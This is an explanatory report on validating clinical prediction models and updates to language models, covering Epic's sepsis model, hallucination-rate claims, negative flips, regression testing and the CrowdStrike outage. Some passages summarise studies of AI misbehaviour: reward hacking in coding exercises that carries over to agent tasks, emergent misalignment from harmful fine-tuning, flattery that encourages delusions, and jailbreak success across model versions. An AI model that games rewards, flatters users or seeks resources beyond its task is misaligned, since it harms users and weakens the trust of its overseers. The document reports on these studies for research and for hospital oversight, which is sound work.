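| Patient | Highest score | Developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | Yes |
| B | 64 | No |
| C | 51 | Yes |
| D | 40 | No |
| E | 33 | No |
| F | 21 | Yes |
| G | 12 | No |
| H | 5 | No |

If the alarm goes off at a score of 35 or more, it flags patients A to D. It catches two of the three patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 67%. Two of its four alarms are right, so its positive predictive value is 50%. Both figures depend on the threshold.

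The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. If each patient who developed sepsis is paired with each one who did not, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. There are 15 pairs here. A scores higher than all five patients without sepsis, C scores higher than four and F scores higher than two, so the AUC is 11/15, or 0.73. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The name comes from a graph of sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, because the area under that graph is the same number.

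### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to about half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model as part of that software, so it was both the model's developer and its integrator. The model calculated a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic's internal documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. By 2021, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model.

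In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

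The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At this threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about one alarm in eight was correct. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 without help. A warning is most useful for patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged just 183 of these patients, one for every 38 stays it flagged.

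Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explained the gap between the two AUC figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

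Another hospital's result fits this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that Cull and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for the same model in 2023, using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. Epic's figure may therefore have been an accurate test score, but a hospital that took it to mean the model would give doctors early warning would still have been misled.

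### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that should come before a hospital uses the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was relatively low. Such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

This is a fair point about the number of alarms, but a higher threshold cannot reduce the number of missed patients or change the AUC, and the model was already missing two in three patients. Other tuning could in principle have changed the AUC, but Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's coefficients, the weights it gave to its inputs, as static, so a hospital could probably adjust little besides the threshold.

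Epic also denied that its model was secret. It said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and that customers could find accuracy figures on its website for users. The researchers had made a slightly different complaint, that developers' performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. A hospital could have read Epic's figures before buying the model, but outside researchers could not easily have checked them.

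The same version also performed poorly in later tests, including one in two county emergency departments, reported in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

### Scores that rise after treatment begins

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The model's score rises at 2:15 pm because of the order, and at 3 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In the records, the model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

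Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, point out that a clinician's order inflates the model's score by an unknown amount, so they judged the model as of 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

According to Dutta and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues found that the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. This suggests that nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from information doctors had already acted on.

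### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic's new test results, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, did not apply to the organisations still using the first version.

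In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four health systems, including Michigan's. They followed 227,091 hospital visits, starting when each system switched over, while the old version kept calculating scores in the background. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

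It also depended less on doctors' earlier actions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

The evidence from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, is less clear. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in performance under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded scores generated after clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. When they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision also improved, so part of the fall may have come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis.

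### One product at different hospitals

All four health systems in the 2026 study had retrained the second version on their own patients' data before using it, but their results still differed. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
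| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of the patients in the test, and perhaps far fewer.

The last row reflects a limit that Epic recommends. During a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If these patients, who got no usable warning, are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference comes partly from how quickly each hospital draws and analyses blood, which a developer cannot test in advance.

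Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins during a stay. It did best where most cases started in the emergency department, and less well at the two sites that were large referral hospitals. The first version showed a similar pattern in a study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The model may therefore perform worst at the hospitals with the sickest patients, which may want it most.

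A single hospital group's average can hide the same problem. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the 198,494 visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below the seriously ill. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

Retraining also limits what a hospital can conclude from tests done elsewhere. Each of these hospitals now runs a model with its own weights, so figures from Epic or another hospital describe a related model rather than the one it runs. In 1998, bank regulators accepted another user's test only if both users ran the same version, and two hospitals that had each retrained the model would not meet that condition.

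### Several true scores for one model

Even when the model and the patients stay the same, the score depends on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same visits:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

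A developer could honestly advertise any of these AUCs. A hospital therefore needs to know the definition before it can use the number.

The model's measured performance also depends on which predictions researchers count. The usual method counts only each patient's highest risk score, taken before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with scoring the predictions made throughout each stay. They analyzed 31,951 stays, using the model's second version without local retraining.

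When each patient had one score, taken from the last eight hours before onset for those with sepsis, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for each true one. With repeated predictions, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The first method does not count false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient with sepsis. Nurses still have to respond to those alarms, so the second method is closer to what they experience.

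The other two teams also scored individual predictions and got better results. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems for sepsis within 12 hours, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. Those hospitals had retrained the model, but it is hard to tell how much that helped because only the Tufts researchers averaged their results by hour of stay.

Hospitals often reduce alarms by silencing further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed correct ones that would have followed. The 2026 study of four health systems recommends silencing alerts, and a hospital that does so should test the model with the silencing switched on.

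### When the patients change

A validation result can also become out of date through drift, even if the model stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe a sepsis alert that a hospital switched off during the 2020 pandemic. Covid-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and low blood oxygen, which are also signs of sepsis. A model built on earlier patients may therefore give many Covid patients high scores whether or not they have sepsis, so staff receive more alarms and each one is less likely to indicate sepsis.

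A model's performance can hold steady over shorter or calmer periods. Mass General Brigham trained its model on patients from early 2023, then measured its performance every week from March to August 2024 without changing it. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline. However, those five and a half months were ordinary, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform if a new disease arrived.

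An alert can also change the records that researchers later use to judge the model. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 these orders help determine whether the patient counts as having sepsis. The model may appear accurate partly because the doctor responded to its alert. This effect was probably small at the four health systems, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version.

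### An error rate for generated notes

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, makes real products like the language model in the hypothetical hospital. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024), it advertised software that "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes" for doctors and nurses. Such software can hallucinate, meaning that it produces incorrect or misleading output. Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is also 1 per 100,000.

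In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. His office had investigated possible violations of the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The office said it found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them.

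Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. The company stressed that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance and that the settlement was not financial. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the agreement records the company's denial.

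The settlement therefore does not establish the true error rate, and a hospital would struggle to measure it. To support a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, the 3/n rule would require staff to check about 300,000 notes without finding one. At 1,000 notes a day, this would take 300 days, and an update during that time would interrupt the count.

The meaning of a claimed error rate depends on its unit. If a note contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 notes, or one every two days at a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe. A hospital given such a figure can ask how many notes were checked, who checked them, how a severe error was defined and which version of the software was used. It can then check a smaller sample of its own notes. That sample would be too small to confirm so low a rate,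 but it could show that the real rate is much higher.

### How many hospitals test their models

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used predictive models, the following shares said that they did each of these for most or all of them:

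| Practice | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on local data | 66% |
| Tested for bias on local data | 53% |
| Monitored the model after installation | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

ASTP's figure for accuracy, from the same year's survey, is somewhat higher at 71%. This may be because ASTP counted only hospitals with predictive AI inside their record systems, while Everson and colleagues also included hospitals whose models ran separately.

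The survey relied on hospitals' own reports and did not establish what a test involved. A hospital may have compared thousands of scores with outcomes or looked through a few dozen cases.

None of the three questions was about updates. A hospital could say that it monitors its models whether it counts their alarms every month or repeats its full validation for each new version. The 53% is therefore at best a rough upper limit on the share of hospitals that routinely recheck most of their models after an update, and the real share could be much lower.

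Hospitals are also adopting software that is harder to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Of those hospitals, 85% got at least some of it from third-party developers. Hospitals can compare a sepsis score with a later diagnosis, but checking a generated note against the conversation takes staff time. Some hospitals adopted generative AI without first testing older models carefully. In the 2024 survey, 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three things in the table already used generative AI.

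### Accurate scores and healthier patients

A study of stored records can show how well a model would have ranked past patients, but not whether its scores would reach the right nurse in time or what the nurse would do next. Mass General Brigham and Tufts went further by running the model silently, so that it calculated scores from live data but staff did not see them. A silent run can reveal late laboratory results or a wrongly connected data field without exposing patients to bad alerts. Because staff do not respond to the scores, it is closer to an integration test than to an end-to-end test.

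Staff at the four health systems did see the alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether fewer patients died. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested better outcomes from Epic's model. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.

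Dutta and colleagues consider this result highly open to bias, partly because an alert can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die in the year before the alert. The next year, there are again 20 deaths, but doctors also diagnose 50 mild cases they would previously have missed, in patients who would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, even though the alert saved no lives.

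A randomised trial would avoid this problem. The hospital would show alerts for randomly chosen patients or wards and compare deaths among everyone admitted, rather than only those diagnosed with sepsis. The trial would test the software, the data connections and the staff together.

Such a trial takes time, and even simpler studies have lagged well behind the software. Michigan's test of the first version appeared about three years after its release, and the first large test of the second version at several health systems came more than three years after its release. Hospitals that adopted either version early had to rely on Epic's figures or do their own testing.

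## Experiments comparing model versions

The second version of Epic's sepsis model scored higher than the first at all four health systems that tested both. Because those scores are averages, the second version could still miss some patients whose sepsis the first would have detected. Researchers can count these cases by running both versions on the same inputs.

Suppose two versions of the language model turn the same 1,000 nurses' notes into entries:

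| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

In a test of 1,000 cases, for example, a model's accuracy would rise from 90% to 92% if an update fixed 50 errors and introduced 30. The 30 new errors are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Some researchers report negative flips as a share of all cases (3% here) and others as a share of the cases the old version got right (3.3%), so published rates are not always comparable.

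A new error can do more harm than the old one it replaces. If nurses have learned that the model misreads one ward's abbreviations, they check those entries by hand, but they have no reason to check the 30 entries that the model used to get right.

### Retrained image classifiers

Negative flips occur even when a developer changes almost nothing. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier twice on the same photographs. The two models had nearly identical error rates, 30.2% and 30.3%, but replacing one with the other produced negative flips on 6.4% of the test images. Independent errors would have produced about 21%, so the models shared many of their errors but not all. Training reduces the average error, and many different sets of weights reach the same average while making mistakes on different images.

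Yan and colleagues at Amazon tried several ways to reduce the flips. In ordinary distillation, training penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, which also teaches it the old model's mistakes. Their method, focal distillation, makes this penalty six times as heavy for images the old model got right. They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of 16 separately trained models.

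| Method | Flips, same design retrained | New model's errors | Flips, larger design | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6.4% | 30.3% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Focal distillation | 2.4% | 30.5% | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Ensembles of 16 | 1.7% | 26.0% | 1.6% | 22.2% |

Focal distillation reduces accuracy somewhat. With the larger design, the new model lost 0.7 points of a 4.4-point improvement. Ensembles reduced both flips and errors, but they need about 16 times the computing power, and the old system has to be an ensemble too. Neither method helped much when the new model had to recognise twice as many kinds of object as the old one, and focal distillation reduced flips only from 8.1% to 7.1% at best.

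A developer has to apply these methods during training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other researchers keep the old model's answers available and choose between the old and new answers case by case. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same problem in security, where a model loses its robustness on particular inputs after some updates.

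### People who know the old version's mistakes

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She does not know this, so her decisions about them may get worse.

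Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they classified 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could also ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so players could not learn to classify the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. A player who accepted all the advice would break even on average, so players had to learn when to trust Marvin to make money.

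After 75 objects, some players got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For instance, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Another group got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. Players with the compatible update did better than players with no update, while those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate than the original.

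A player who keeps trusting Marvin on the same objects after an update can lose most of their earnings. Among 100 objects, a player who knows exactly when the original Marvin is wrong accepts 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. Suppose the update corrects all 20 old errors but introduces 15 new ones among those 80 objects. A player who still accepts Marvin's answers on the 80 objects now accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents.

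The players eventually learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of every decision at once. A nurse may learn days later, or never, that an alarm was wrong, so relearning could take much longer on a ward. But an update does less harm where staff check every output, and a developer can tell users where the errors now occur.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often such updates might arise. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The extra records improved every model's AUC, but the updated models made errors on between 24% and 60% of the cases the originals had got right. These rates are probably unusually high because a model trained on 200 records is a poor starting point. Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only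 slightly, but further gains reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by adapting the penalty to individual users.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of language model versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly. GPT-4 became better at questions that require combining several facts, but less willing to answer sensitive ones. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that the researchers checked whether the code ran, but not whether it was correct.

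In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining, although news reports treated the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test measured behaviour rather than ability, since a model may have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. They also found that all 500 numbers in the prime number test were prime, a flaw reported in TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the March version could score well without doing any arithmetic. The decline disappeared when the test used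 500 composite numbers instead.

The figures of 84% and 51% seem to come from a later version of the test, since a set containing only primes cannot measure how well a model distinguishes primes from composites. The objection about the choice of numbers therefore does not apply to these figures, but a different prompt might still have produced better answers in June. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost ability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

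Changed behaviour can disrupt a deployer as much as lost ability. If the hospital sends the same instructions after an update, it gets the new behaviour, whatever the model could do with other instructions. The hospital can respond to changed behaviour by rewriting its instructions, but it cannot restore an ability the model has lost.

Performance also fluctuated over time. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT monthly and found that its score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, while its score for recognising emotions rose from 25% in June to 29% in July and was back at 25% in September.

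### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies look at individual questions as well as averages. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the open model Qwen the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the difference between versions was larger than the usual variation between repeated answers, which in practice meant at least two answers in ten.

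Accuracy rose 2.8 points, from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and worse on 254. Most of these changes were large, with at least half of the changed questions gaining or losing nine or ten correct answers out of ten. Qwen 3 was also worse at law. Updating Meta's open model from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered it in physics. Cacioli's figures for Llama are less reliable, because the paper gives two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591.

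Some of this movement is expected by chance. A question that the old version always answered correctly can only get worse, and one it always got wrong can only improve. Cacioli also randomly swapped the two versions' labels and found that up to 299 Qwen questions could appear to get worse, more than the 254 that did. But swapping the labels only reverses the direction of a change, so the test is little help in judging whether the 254 losses are real. It shows only that they are no more numerous than an even split of gains and losses would produce.

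Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found negative flips, where the old version is right and the new one is wrong, in six updates of open models. All six updates raised average accuracy. One question asks what a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old version of Qwen correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the result of counting only one weekday. In one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the update, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those.

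Sheng and Lu tested whether a deployer could predict the flips. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence in its answer predicted them well among questions that the old model had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. A deployer usually does not know which questions those are, and across all the questions the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Other signals worked better for difficult mathematics and code, but no signal worked best for every task and update.

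They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but discards some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three combinations of model and task they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The method also requires the old model to remain available.

Newer versions are not always safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families. Attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded more often with the newer GPT and Claude models, and less often with the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that harmful responses were easier to obtain from the third generation of Google's Gemma than from the second or fourth, though three runs per model are too few to establish the difference. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*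 (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make them more resistant to attack.

In the earlier calculation, a hospital was 99% sure that each update had not raised the failure rate. That figure looks far too high as a general assumption, given that half of the model families in one study became less safe by its measure. Deliberate attacks are a different test from nurses' notes, so a hospital might justify more confidence for its own task, but it would need evidence from that task.

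A version can also change without a new name. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. On the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did on the website.

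Kirgis and colleagues tested the model offered under one name twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the developer can point that name to a new version at any time. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and their human graders agreed only moderately.

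### Side effects of further training

Retraining a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. Kaplan reviews several such experiments. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's safety training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat in coding exercises also behaved badly in other tests. Further safety training improved its answers in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted when the model carried out tasks as an agent, so a developer that repeated only the chat tests would have missed it.

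The size of the effect varies. In 2025, Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and found harmful answers in only 0.68% of cases, up from 0.07% before. In 2026, Nghiem and colleagues compared training topics across six models and found that bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most damaging. Long training on harmless instructions also made models more likely to flatter users and agree with them.

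Kaplan's own experiment shows how a test can miss such a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. The model can reason step by step before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan then tested whether the model would decline offers of more resources or access than its task required, and counted refusals as safe answers. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe answers fell, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

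| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers lost, reasoning on | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Safe answers lost, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

When 75% of the answers in its training data were harmful, the model looked almost unchanged with reasoning on, but the same weights gave harmful medical advice in 42% of cases with reasoning off. An integrator may turn reasoning off to save time and money, so a hospital needs to know which setting the developer tested and treat a change of setting as an update.

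The experiment used far more harmful data than a careful developer would allow, so it does not show how often real updates have such effects. Training on correct advice alone had little effect on most measures. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 87% to 79%, but the test had only 35 requests, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Regression tests when answers vary

Because a language model's answers vary, it can fail a regression test without having changed. Suppose it always gets 800 of 1,000 notes right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%. If the hospital runs it twice, the number of notes that are right the first time and wrong the second will be about:

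200 × ½ × ½ = 50

That is more than the 30 real negative flips in the example at the start of this section. In practice, models may vary less. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for the other.

Many developers let testers remove most of the randomness by making the model choose the most likely next word each time. This makes the test repeatable but gives only one answer per question. Cacioli compared this method with sampling ten varied answers per question for the Llama update. The single-answer method missed 179 of 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it reported were within the model's normal variation. If a model goes from answering a question correctly nine times in ten to six times in ten, it may still give the same answer in this test, but users will see four times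 as many errors on that question.

Repeated sampling solves much of this problem. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for fairly reliable results across a whole test. A hospital can also compare the old version with itself first, which Kaplan calls a null test. The differences show how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

A paired comparison makes better use of the same cases. In the opening example, accuracy rose by 2 points. If the hospital treats the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate sets of notes, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the update may have made the model worse. But the versions agree on 920 notes, being both right or both wrong, and only the other 80 provide evidence of a difference. The standard error of the gain is then about:

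√(50 + 30) / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The interval narrows to between 0.2 and 3.8 points, which suggests a real improvement on average. The hospital still has to decide whether any of the 30 new errors could hurt a patient.

Rephrased questions add less evidence than new ones. Kaplan had a model rephrase each of 30 questions about resources and access in six ways, but counted them as 30 questions rather than 180. Similarly, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) collected 2,100 responses from three OpenAI models but analysed them as 210 conversations. With 30 questions, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points when the model almost always answered safely, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

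An integrator may have spent months adjusting its prompts to the old version, so a test with those prompts puts the new version at a disadvantage. The test still shows what would happen if the developer switched models before the integrator had time to adjust. If the integrator revises its prompts after this test, the hospital should test them on fresh notes, as it would a retrained model.

The grader may also be a language model, since people cannot read thousands of answers after every update. If the grader's developer updates it between two tests, the scores can change even though the tested model has not. The hospital should therefore keep the old model's answers and have the same version of the grader score both sets. Kaplan argues that the grader's consistent mistakes then largely cancel out, unless it cannot detect any of the change in the model. For example, a grader that never detects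 missing drug doses would give the old and new versions the same score even if the new one omitted doses more often.

Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies twice, and most of the variation came from the tested models. Adding questions would therefore have improved the measurement more than improving the grader. A consistent grader can still be wrong, and the evidence that this one was correct is limited. It agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but one of the two reviewers was an AI assistant, and only that reviewer labelled the whole sample. The scoring rule also affected results in the Gemma study, where harmful success rates were at least twice as high when every non-refusal counted as harmful as when the content was checked.

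### From benchmarks to wards

The question-by-question studies by Cacioli and by Sheng and Lu used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Researchers can run models of this size on a single graphics processor, and Sheng and Lu could also examine their models' internal signals. Leading commercial models are much stronger, so they may have fewer flips on the same exam questions. But a hospital's notes contain abbreviations, omissions and local habits that exam questions do not, so the hospital cannot learn from any benchmark how many flips to expect on its notes.

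Comparisons of commercial products are closer to actual use but harder to interpret. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* points out that researchers who compare whole platforms cannot tell whether the model caused a change, because the developer may have altered the software around it. This is a serious problem for someone studying models, but it matters less to a hospital deciding whether to accept an update, since its patients are exposed to the whole product.

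Anyone who keeps the weights of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 can repeat Cacioli's comparison years from now. Researchers who test closed models can't be sure of being able to do the same. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbot answers about dementia care, lists a dated name for GPT-5 but does not claim that this was the exact version tested in April 2026. For Mistral's model, it lists only a name ending in "latest". If a hospital stores every test input and answer with the model name, settings and date, researchers can at least grade the old answers again after the model is gone.

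## Incidents and recalls after updates

Comparing two versions on stored cases reveals only the faults that those cases and scores can detect. Other faults appear once people use the new version. Developers have three main ways to limit the harm. They can send an update to a few users or machines before the rest (a staged release), watch how it performs in use (monitoring), and restore the previous version (a rollback). A small first stage helps only if monitoring reveals the fault before the next stage begins, and if the old version is still available.

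### An update without a first stage

A simple example comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that the file caused about 8.5 million Windows computers to crash. Hospitals, banks and airlines lost systems they needed for daily work.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. Its program could supply 20 values for the rules to check, but the template for this kind of rule had 21 fields. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value, and the rules worked for months. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker was also designed for 21 values.

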